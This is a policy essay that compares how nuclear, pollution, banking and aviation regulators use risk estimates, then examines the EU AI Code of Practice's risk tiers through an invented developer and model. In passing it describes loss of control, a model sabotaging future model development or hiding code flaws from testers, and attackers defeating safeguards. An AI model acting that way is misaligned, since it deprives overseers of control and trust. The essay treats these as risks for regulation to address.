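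A method for estimating the overall risk became available in 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years later, two inquiries asked the NRC to explain how safe a reactor should be. After trials, the NRC adopted two numerical objectives in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first objective allowed an annual risk of roughly 1 in 2 million.

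To compare a plant with these objectives, an analyst has to estimate how often equipment failures would damage the reactor's core and whether the containment building would then hold. For cases where it fails, the analyst also has to estimate which way the wind would blow, how fast people could leave and how many would die from the radiation. The NRC looked for numbers that required fewer of these steps. In 1990, the commissioners called a core-damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". At that limit, 100 reactors would average one damaged core a century.

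The NRC had more trouble setting a limit on releases of radioactive material. In its 1986 policy, it suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". Staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The NRC abandoned that figure and instead limited the chance that containment fails after core damage to one in ten. Together with the core-damage benchmark, this allows a release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the abandoned figure. Regulators later settled on the frequency of a large *early* release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate.

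None of these figures is a condition of a license. The commissioners wrote in 1990 that the uncertainties were too great to make them one, even though a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health objectives required. Travers (2001) wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation" but influenced the NRC's decisions. The policy mattered most when the NRC wanted to require existing plants to make improvements beyond what adequate protection called for. Under NRC guidelines, a cut in core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year is clearly substantial, but the improvement must also justify its cost.

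Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, uses the same measures for changes that plant owners request. Suppose an owner wants to test a backup pump every three months instead of monthly, and calculates that this would raise the core-damage frequency by 5 in 10 million a year. The guide treats any increase below 1 in a million a year as very small. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the NRC will consider the change if the plant's total core-damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000. It normally will not consider a larger increase. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. Even for a small increase, the owner must also comply with existing regulations or obtain an exemption, preserve safety margins and layers of protection, and monitor the results.

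Outsiders have found the estimates hard to trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and the same owner. The owner first estimated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at the newer plant as at the older one, but later recalculations reduced the difference to a factor of two. The plants may really have differed, but a change that large suggests that the results depended heavily on the analysts' assumptions. The group also found that a backup shutdown system had been much less reliable in practice than estimated.

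### Twenty years of toxic air pollution

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit their emissions to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Congress did not put a number on that margin, but the duty was plainly about risk. By 1990, the EPA had listed eight pollutants and regulated seven, including asbestos, mercury and benzene.

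The duty was hardest to apply to carcinogens, because scientists could not identify a safe level for many of them. Read literally, it might have required zero emissions and closed whole industries. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose limits, which gave officials a reason to delay listing it until they knew how to set them. For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, the agency based its limits on what available technology could achieve.

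A federal appeals court rejected that approach in 1987, in a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council. It held that the EPA must first decide what level of risk was acceptable, without considering cost, and could consider cost and feasibility only when adding the margin of safety. The court added that "safe" did not mean free of risk. When the EPA set limits for benzene in 1989, it said it would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

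The duty now had a usable number, but Congress no longer wanted to start with it. In the 1990 amendments, Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to base its first limits on technology. For existing plants in an industry with at least 30 sources, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. Officials could calculate this from measured emissions without having to determine how many cancers each chemical caused. Over the next fifteen years or so, the EPA set limits for more than 150 categories of industrial source.

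Within eight years of setting a technology-based limit, the EPA must assess the remaining risk and tighten the limit if people still lack an ample margin of safety. The agency has often missed this deadline, but the review can lead to stricter limits. In 2016, the EPA sharply raised its estimate of how readily ethylene oxide causes cancer. Four years later, it found the remaining risk from a group of chemical plants unacceptable because of that gas and required further cuts. Under a duty based only on technology, the agency would have had no reason to reconsider the gas's toxicity.

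Health records could not have confirmed the estimate directly. If 10,000 people each faced an extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected increase would be one case, added to about 4,000 that would occur anyway. The EPA calculates the risk from emissions, weather models and studies of workers or animals. It publishes the calculation for comment, so companies and residents can at least dispute its assumptions.

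### Banks and the thousand-year loss

Banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors. In 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on minimum amounts of capital based on fixed weights for broad types of loan. A bank needed the same capital for a loan to a healthy company as for an equal loan to one near bankruptcy, so it had little reason to avoid the weaker borrower.

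In 2004, the Committee let banks use their own models for loan losses, as it already did for trading losses. An approved bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default and, under the more advanced option, how much the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula converted these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

Supervisors can check a model's predictions of frequent events. If a trading model's loss estimate is meant to cover 99% of days, losses should exceed it on two or three days in a 250-day year, and ten such days would put the bank in a "red zone" with a higher capital requirement. Nobody has the thousands of years of records needed to check an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss in the same way. Even estimates of the probability of default are based on little data for large companies and other banks,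 because they rarely default.

In 2013, the Committee published a comparison of how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. Depending on whose estimates it used, a bank with capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets could have reported from about 8% to 12%, though most banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. Different methods could explain some of this variation, but banks also save money by underestimating risk. In a 2022 study of German loans, the economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that banks had systematically underreported risk, especially when they had more to gain from it.

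The Committee's 2017 reforms let banks keep using their models but limited how far the models could lower capital requirements. Under the "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure produced by the Committee's standard weights. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, the capital it must hold rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The reforms also stopped banks from using their own estimates of loss on loans to large companies and other banks.

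Governments have been slow to apply the floor. During the pandemic, the Committee delayed its deadline for the full 72.5% by a year, to January 2028. The EU started at 50% in January 2025, and its regulation schedules 55% for 2026 and 72.5% for 2030, with some concessions until the end of 2032. Britain plans to start in January 2027. Canada reached 67.5% and in February 2025 postponed further increases indefinitely. US regulators proposed their version in 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025. However, a 2010 statute already prevents large American banks from using models to go below the ordinary requirement.

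### When probabilities last

| Field | Could data support the estimate? | Could outsiders check it? | What remains of the risk test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hardware | Usually, from records of part failures | Yes, the regulator can review the calculation | The one-in-a-billion guideline, beside the ban on single failures |
| Aircraft software | No, testing would take too long | They can check the development work, but not the failure rate | Severity determines the level |
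| Nuclear power | Partly, since parts fail often but cores rarely melt | Yes, but results depend heavily on assumptions | Core-damage and early-release benchmarks, beside engineering rules |
| Toxic air pollution | Partly, since cancer risk at low doses is an extrapolation | Yes, the EPA publishes its calculations | A review after the technology-based limits |
| Banking | Yes for ordinary loans, no for extreme losses | With difficulty, because banks hold the data | Models still set capital above the floor |

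Regulators did not always trust estimates based on good data. The Committee limited banks' models even though banks have records of millions of loans, far more evidence than anyone has about damaged reactor cores. A bank that reported less risk needed less capital, so it benefited immediately from an optimistic estimate. A nuclear operator also benefits from a low risk estimate, but it still has to satisfy the engineering rules.

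Poor data did not always end the risk test either. The EPA cannot observe a one-in-a-million cancer risk, but it calculates the risk itself, and since 1990 disputes over the result have not delayed the first cuts in pollution. Under the 1970 act, such disputes could delay all cuts. The risk test seems to last longer when a regulator can act without waiting for the result. Four fields are too few to prove this, and lobbying and politics also shaped all of them.

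### How far frontier AI is comparable

Like an aircraft engineer, a frontier AI developer would struggle to estimate how often its software will fail, and like a bank, it has an incentive to report a low risk. Nobody can test every situation in which people might use a general-purpose model, and waiting for catastrophes to establish a failure rate would defeat the purpose of regulation. The developer also holds much of the relevant information, so outsiders may struggle to verify its estimates. These precedents suggest that a regulator would be more likely to require specific work or impose a fixed minimum than to accept the developer's probability. A risk test could also remain in the law but go largely unused, as HIPAA's expert method seems to have in many hospitals.

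DO-178 looks like the closest precedent, but it depends on conditions that AI lacks. Engineers can trace a written requirement to particular lines of aircraft code, but an AI developer cannot point to the part of a trained model that implements "do not help with a cyberattack". DO-178 has had four editions in thirty years, and aircraft generations are 10 or 20 years apart, while AI developers release new models within months of the last ones. Rushby's argument also relies on the fleet being small in its first months of service. A popular model can reach millions of people within days of release, although a developer could choose to start with a few customers.

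Attackers also make AI risk different from the risk of mechanical failure. People who misuse AI can choose the moment when a failure would do most damage, try repeatedly and share what works, whereas a part such as a hydraulic pump fails without intent. Nuclear regulators faced a version of this problem in 1980, when their advisers listed sabotage among the reasons why nobody could confidently show a core-melt frequency far below 1 in 10,000.

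The pollution model would be easier to copy in one respect, since a regulator could require the safeguards that the best developers already use and assess the remaining risk later. But nobody can measure the harm an AI safeguard prevents as directly as a plant can measure how much of a chemical leaves its chimney. The small number of firms is also a problem. For industries with fewer than 30 sources, the Clean Air Act bases the standard on the best five sources instead of the best 12%. If the Code's safety chapter covers 5 to 15 providers, the best five would be at least a third of them and possibly all.

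None of these regulators came to judge risk only by what a product could do. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths among a plant's neighbors, but it is still a harmful event with a probability. The nuclear equivalent of a capability score would be the reactor's power output. The closest AI equivalent of core damage might be the probability that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards and completes a dangerous task. Even DO-178, which drops the probability for software, sets the level by where the software runs. The same program might need level A in a flight-control computer and level D in a system whose failure would only slightly increase the crew's workload.

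## What does the EU Code make of the AI Act's risk duty?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act sets an open duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, expands this duty into ten commitments, most of them with more detailed measures. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in line with the Act's definition of risk. They also have to define tiers based on what their models can do, and use those tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

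The AI Act tied the duty to capability before the Code was drafted. Article 3(65) limits "systemic risk" to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread widely. A danger that weaker models create just as easily is not a systemic risk, however probable or severe it is. The drafters called this link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition, in a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But using capability to define which risks count does not require using it to decide how much of each risk is acceptable.

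### Identifying the risks

Suppose a company called Alder wants to release a model called Heron. Alder first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it needs at each tier. It must then do a full assessment of Heron before release.

Under Commitment 2, Alder must identify the systemic risks that could come from Heron. Appendix 1.4 names four that every signatory has to include:

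- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Alder cannot leave out any of these risks just because it seems improbable. It also has to look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, such as threats to privacy or a dangerous concentration of power.

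The Code lists 37 possible sources of risk for Alder to consider. Fourteen are capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and ten are propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. The remaining 13 include how the company releases the model, how many people use it, and how many attackers might misuse it and how motivated they are. At this stage, the Code covers most of the factors that make equally capable models differ in risk.

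Alder writes scenarios for each risk. One cyberattack scenario might involve criminals using Heron to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

### Estimating probability and severity

Commitment 3 requires Alder to analyze each risk. Alder collects information that does not depend on Heron, such as records of past attacks, and maps how the model could lead to harm. It also tests Heron, using testers who must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios. If real criminals would connect Heron to hacking tools, the testers should too. Independent evaluators normally have to run tests as well.

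Under Measure 3.4, Alder must then use this evidence to "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk". Its methods must be at least state of the art and take account of the earlier findings and any serious incidents. But the estimate may be in numbers, words or both. The measure's examples include a single score such as "moderate", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and percentage ranges combined with ranges of damage in euros.

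This freedom makes the estimate easier to produce but harder to check. One company might use "unlikely" and "high" for a 2% chance of €100 million in damage, an expected loss of €2 million. Another might use the same words for a 20% chance of €10 billion in damage, an expected loss of €2 billion. Their reports would look the same, although the second risk is a thousand times as large.

### How the tiers work

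Measure 4.1 requires Alder to describe and justify, in its Framework, how it will decide whether risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define systemic risk tiers that meet three conditions:

- Their definition is "in terms of model capabilities", but "may additionally incorporate" propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

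For any other systemic risk, Alder may use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

Because of the word "additionally", Alder could define a tier by Heron's hacking ability, with or without expected damage, but not by expected damage alone, even if Alder's risk estimates were unusually good. The requirement that tiers be measurable also favors test scores, because nobody can measure the probability of a rare attack as directly as a model's success rate on a set of tasks.

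In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk", so a tier should represent risk even though it is defined by capability. Alder may derive its tiers from a risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, but Measure 4.1 doesn't require this. It requires Alder to justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. A company could offer a much looser argument for this than Koessler's derivation.

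Alder's tiers for cyberattacks might look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do in tests | What Alder requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find simple flaws in small programs | Monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Take over a simulated company network in at least 50% of attempts | Tier 1 monitoring, output filters, and vetting of users who want help with hacking tasks |
| 3 | Take over a simulated power grid in at least 50% of attempts | No release |

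Heron takes over the company network in 43% of attempts. That is below the threshold for tier 2, but Alder must also apply an "appropriate" safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment and failures of safeguards. For example, users might improve Heron after release, testers might have missed part of its ability, or attackers might find a way around its filters. The Code gives no figure for the margin. If Alder uses ten percentage points, it treats 40% as the threshold and puts Heron in tier 2. If it uses five, Heron stays in tier 1.

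### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, Alder may develop, release or use Heron only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It makes this decision itself and does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval. If the risks are unacceptable, or Alder can foresee that they soon will be, it must take appropriate measures before going ahead. These include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and then identifying and analysing the risks again and deciding whether they are acceptable.

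Suppose Alder adds the tier 2 safeguards and assesses Heron again. Without its safeguards, the model still succeeds in 43% of attempts, so its tier has not changed. Alder has to show that the safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. One model can therefore pass while another with the same score fails, so the written process is not a capability rule for models in the higher tiers.

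The outcome is less certain for a model with low scores. If Heron had succeeded in only 25% of attempts, Alder's Framework would have allowed release with monitoring alone. But Measure 4.1 requires the company to "take into account" everything it learned from identifying and analyzing the risk, including the number of users and the risk's estimated probability and severity. An official could cite that requirement to ask why a tier 1 model with 50 million unvetted users was acceptable.

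But the measure does not specify how much weight the estimate should have. Alder could record the probability as "unlikely", include that in its report and then decide by the tier alone. If the AI Office routinely accepted such reports, the duty could in practice become a capability rule for low-scoring models without any change to the Code.

### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand attack, given how the company releases its model. Its examples range from filtering training data to allowing only vetted users access. A filter may work well on a company's own servers but do little for a model that anyone can download and modify, so the release method affects what Alder has to do.

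Commitment 6 concerns theft and unauthorized access. Alder must choose a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and capable outside groups that don't work for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Alder may replace the protections in the Code's appendix, such as encryption or background checks, with others that achieve the same objectives.

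A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that the public can download. This is a true capability rule, because it has no condition about users, attackers or the probability of theft. The reason for the exemption is probably that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But it's unclear from the text whether Heron would be exempt if it were worse than the downloadable model overall but better at biology.

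The Code also reduces the work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Alder may not need outside evaluators to test a smaller version of Heron, for example. The smaller model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be no higher than Heron's, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. Alder must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any weaker safeguards or other changes that would materially raise the risk. Unlike the security exemption, this provision depends on both capability and evidence about risk.

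### Reporting to the AI Office

Under Commitment 7, Alder gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases Heron. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also include the risk estimates, the relevant test results and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. For each relevant test, Alder supplies at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs.

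These requirements give officials the information to judge risk as well as capability. The AI Office could reject a justification that relied on test scores and ignored the model's large number of users. But if officials check only that each part of the report is present, the requirements become a checklist.

### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

The chapter contains definite rules, required procedures and open terms, often within one measure.

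| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Examine the four named risks; give the AI Office the Framework within five business days of its approval; normally report a death involving the model within ten days of learning of the involvement |
| Procedures | Write scenarios; test the model; estimate the risk; define tiers; reassess after adding safeguards |
| Open matters | How much risk is acceptable; where each tier begins; how large the safety margin should be; which safeguards are "appropriate" |

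Deadlines are the easiest part to enforce because an official only has to check dates, but a company could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model. A company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. If Alder notifies the Commission on March 1 and plans to release Heron on April 1, it must approve its Framework by March 18.

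Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for risk within a company, contains something like a safe harbor. The Code presumes that a signatory meets the measure if it assigns four types of responsibility in a specified way, suited to the risks of its models. For example, a board committee or similar independent body must oversee risk management, and an executive who does not also run research or product development must support and monitor it. The drafters could specify these roles without knowing how dangerous a model was, but they had no comparable template for acceptable risk.

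The Code defines its open terms in ways that limit a company's choices but set no numerical threshold. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "Best practice" means what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best methods at a given time, and "state of the art" goes beyond that, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A signatory that must meet the state of the art therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. Judge Hand reasoned similarly when he held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their boats with working radios, even though radios were not yet standard in the industry.

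But there are perhaps only 5 to 15 providers, so much of the evidence about what is state of the art will come from those same companies. They may also start from the same documents. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with sample wording and blank sections. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with the Code, but a company short of time may still find it easier to fill in the blanks than to work out its own method. If several companies do this, their similar Frameworks could look like evidence of an accepted practice.

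### Clauses that resist hardening

Some of the Code's recitals, the introductory clauses that guide its interpretation, discourage a checklist approach. Under recital (i), readers should interpret every commitment and measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. If Alder split its testing of a dangerous ability across several tests so that no single score reached a threshold, the AI Office could cite this recital to argue that Alder had defeated the purpose of its tiers.

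Recital (i) also mentions the probability and severity of harm, but only as a guide to doubtful cases in Appendix 1, which covers risk identification. An official who wanted to interpret the tiers in Measure 4.1 by probability and severity would have to rely on the recital's general reference to purpose, or on the requirement to take the risk analysis into account.

Recital (f) gives credit for more efficient methods with equal or better safety results. Suppose Alder develops a cheaper method of detecting hacking, and it stops as many attacks as the usual filters. The recital supports using it, but if those attacks are rare, Alder will struggle to prove that its method works as well.

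The recital protects a company that departs from current practice, but a successful alternative could become a new expectation. The recital adds that such methods merit "consideration for wider adoption", so Alder's competitors might later have to explain why they had not copied Alder's method.

### From the third draft to the final text

The final Code, published in July 2025, is less prescriptive in several places than the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), which came out four months earlier.

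| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, numerical risk estimates, or a combination | Capabilities, with other metrics as optional additions |
| Tier that a company must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
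| Risk estimates | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers, words or a mixture |
| Quality of tests reported to the AI Office | At least that of work accepted by a major machine learning conference or leading journal | Valid and reproducible results |
| Security | At least a fixed level, "RAND SL3" | A goal that the company sets, covering specified types of attacker |
| Safety commitments | 16 | 10 |

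The drafters cut the Code's commitments from 16 to ten, but the change is smaller than it looks because they moved some requirements instead of deleting them. Outside evaluation, for example, no longer has its own commitment but remains in an appendix. Security also changed less than it seems. The third draft used a security level from the research organization RAND that covered insiders and well-resourced attackers not working for a state. The final text still requires companies to defend against similar groups.

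Companies had pressed for a looser text. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called some provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and said they would use up limited resources for managing risk. But industry pressure is not the only explanation for the loosening. The drafters had already removed numerical performance targets from the second draft because companies could meet many of them without making their models safer. One target was based on the hours engineers spent drawing out a model's abilities, so a slow team could meet it more easily than a skilled one.

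The final text no longer requires a company to name in advance a tier at which it considers the risk unacceptable. If a model reaches the company's highest tier, the company can add a higher one, but it has to justify and record the change. However, companies can no longer define tiers without including capabilities. In the third draft, one sample tier for loss of control described only a behavior, which was sabotaging the development of future models. Under the final text, a company would also have to specify a capability, such as being able to insert hidden flaws into code without testers noticing.

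The final chapter does not explain why capability became compulsory in the tiers. In the third draft, the drafters had limited companies' forecasts to capabilities after hearing that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict, and the same concern could have shaped the tiers. But they had also wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", and capability is a proxy for risk. Whether it was an unnecessary one depends on whether companies could have produced risk estimates reliable enough to replace it.

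The drafters made the measure on estimating risk more clearly about risk, while making the tiers more dependent on capability. The third draft listed "a compilation of model evaluation results and other information" as one possible form of estimate, so a company might have submitted little more than test scores. The final measure requires an estimate of probability and severity, and all of its examples describe a level of risk.

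Outside groups disagreed about how closely systemic risk should be tied to a model's capabilities. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, argued that nobody could reasonably assess "harmful manipulation" without linking it to specific high-impact capabilities. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected that the draft already read the Act too narrowly, because it made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional if they did not result directly from such capabilities.

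The final text partly reflects CDT's position, since signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. But a risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. If Heron gave millions of job applicants biased advice, and weaker models gave equally biased advice, Alder could conclude that the problem fell outside the chapter before estimating the harm.

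## Who fills the gaps the EU Code leaves?

The Code leaves companies to decide how much systemic risk is acceptable and which safeguards are appropriate. In 2026, the AI Office, its contractors, the signatories and outside researchers began filling in some of the detail. None of them changed the Code's text, and little of what they produced is binding.

| Step | Part of the Code concerned | How specific is the result? | Does it bind anyone? |
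|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce meeting, 27 March | Forecasts (Measure 1.1) and risk scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Topics for joint work | No |
| AI Office's remarks to the Taskforce, 17 July | Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) and risk acceptance (Commitment 4) | General views without figures | No |
| AI Office's information requests, late August | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring | Written questions | Companies risk fines for misleading answers |
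| GovAI's report on biological risk, 19 October | Mainly risk analysis, safeguards and reporting | Nine recommendations | No |
| Report on Commitment 8, 28 October | Responsibility for risk (Measure 8.1) | A detailed checklist | Apparently not |
| AI Office's contract with a group led by the consulting firm Capgemini | Risk modeling and model tests (Commitment 3) | Methods and tools to be developed | Only the contractors |

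### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce in early 2026 and chairs it. The taskforce is meant to help the Code's 29 signatories apply the Code consistently, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta did not sign the Code and is not a member.

On 27 March, the Taskforce discussed shared forecasts of when models would reach higher risk tiers. Each company already has to estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and it may draw on forecasts made with other providers. But a joint forecast needs a common event, and companies define their own tiers. Alder, the invented company in the earlier example, starts tier 2 when a model takes over a simulated company network in half of its attempts. A competitor might use another simulation, or require success in 70% of attempts. If the two agreed to forecast when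 a model would first succeed half the time on the same simulation, both could conveniently start a tier at that point. Shared forecasts could therefore lead to shared capability thresholds, even if nobody intended them to.

The same meeting covered scenarios for harmful manipulation, which is harder to test than hacking. Testers can see whether a model has taken over a simulated network, but they cannot run an election to find out whether the model would change the result. A useful scenario has to describe who uses the model, whom they target, how the messages reach people and what harm follows. This makes companies consider users and circumstances as well as capability. However, a busy team may copy the shared scenarios and look for no others.

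On 17 July, the AI Office explained how data on a model's use after release could help companies assess risk. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes such data as a complement to tests before release. Suppose Alder releases its model, Heron, to 50 million people and expects 50 of them to try to use it to attack a hospital. Alder then finds from its logs that 5,000 accounts have tried. Heron's test scores have not changed, so it stays in the same tier. But if the same share of attempts succeed, Alder should now expect 100 times as many successful attacks. Usage data is also incomplete, since a developer sees little of what people do with a model they have downloaded.

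The AI Office also commented on the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' Frameworks, which let a company relax its safeguards because competitors have released models with weaker ones. If a competitor offered a model as good at hacking as Heron but without filters, Alder could argue that removing Heron's filters would add little harm, since criminals would use the competitor's model anyway. This argument is about the probability of harm, and it might be correct for Alder alone. But the competitor could then cite Alder's decision as a reason not to add filters of its own.

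The AI Office answered that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* also reports. That makes the clauses harder to invoke, but "exceptional" and "appropriate" are open terms too, so Alder still would not know whether one reckless competitor was enough to justify using them.

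Other accounts of the meeting make its results sound more definite. Digital Magazin, a German outlet, writes that a company using a marginal-risk clause must document which competing model it means and which checks it will still carry out, and that testing a model once and ticking the box no longer meets the Commission's expectations. Neither of CADE's summaries contains these details. Measure 3.5 already required monitoring after release, so the AI Office was explaining an existing commitment on that point. A compliance officer who relied on the German article might still add two new items to a checklist.

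### A checklist for Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1, the Code's closest thing to a safe harbor, covers four kinds of responsibility for risk. At Alder, a board committee might oversee risk, the head of research might own the risks from new models, a chief risk officer might support and monitor that work, and internal auditors might check whether the arrangements are adequate. The 28 October report interprets the measure and turns it into a detailed checklist.

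The EU Publications Office's catalogue lists the report's author as DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. The entry names no individual author and does not present the report as the Commission's official position. The abstract describes legal research on how to interpret Commitment 8, based on each measure's wording, purpose and surrounding law. The report also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations.

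EU bodies also publish work that they do not endorse. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's research center, carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The October report's standing therefore remains uncertain, which matters to a company that follows the checklist. If the Commission had adopted the report as a guideline, *Dansk Rørindustri* would require officials to give good reasons for departing from it. A company relying on a research report could argue that its approach was reasonable, but it would have a weaker claim to be treated as the report recommends.

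The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and offers priorities but no such checklist for Measures 8.2 and 8.3. That reason is debatable, since Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture", which seems much harder to pin down than a list of roles. An official can tell from an organization chart whether Alder has a risk committee, but would need to interview staff to learn whether they feel free to report bad news.

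The report's methods leave some room for judgment. Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, could support a simpler structure at a small company. Another principle, *effet utile*, favors interpretations that give a provision practical effect, so Alder could not comply by setting up a committee that never meets. But the roles and the resources behind them don't show how dangerous Heron is, so Alder could complete the checklist and still misjudge Heron's capabilities and users.

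### Who designs the tests?

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods but does not prescribe a particular hacking or biology test. The AI Office has hired outside organizations to develop methods for both fields.

For cyber risks, the EU chose a consortium of Capgemini, the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists Capgemini's tasks as modeling emerging risks, developing evaluation tools, designing "technical compliance methodologies" and assessing models on demand. A risk model might trace how criminals would find a flaw, write an attack and reach a hospital's records, and estimate how likely each step is. The evaluation tools are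 more likely to score models on finding flaws and writing attacks, because testers can run those steps in a laboratory.

ITPro speculates that the work could lead to mandatory audits before release, but a contract cannot create such a duty. The tests could still become hard to avoid. If Alder learned that officials would run a particular set of tests on Heron, it would want to run them first and might tune its safeguards to them.

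A separate consortium, led by the research organization FAR.AI, works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organization in the consortium, announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the AI Office. The Commission also plans a European center of expertise for evaluating models, with special provision for cybersecurity, to start work in 2027. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), the center will support independent evaluations before release and the AI Office's regulatory work.

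The AI Office is also working out who may carry out evaluations. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, so they have to know who counts as qualified. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, to help the Commission develop requirements. The AI Office has since published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The requirements could end up working like an approved list of evaluators, although the report does not create one.

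A second workshop, planned for January 2027, concerns evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November asks what these evaluators should be able to see, such as training data, internal usage logs, monitoring systems and incident records. An evaluator with that access could check whether Alder had ignored the 5,000 suspicious accounts, which a test of Heron would not reveal. The call also asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators. Officials could easily check a public grade, but it would not guarantee that an evaluator had seen the right records.

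### Comparable biological-risk assessments

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, is a member of the consortium that FAR.AI leads. Its 19 October report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, says that AI Office officials struggle to compare companies' results because the companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

The choice of baseline can considerably change how much an AI model appears to help. Suppose 30% of beginners complete a laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 20% using the internet and 10% using only a textbook. A company could report that the model made success 1.5 times as likely by using the internet group as its baseline, or three times as likely by using the textbook group. Researchers call this improvement "uplift", and one of GovAI's nine recommendations is to report it in a standard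 format.

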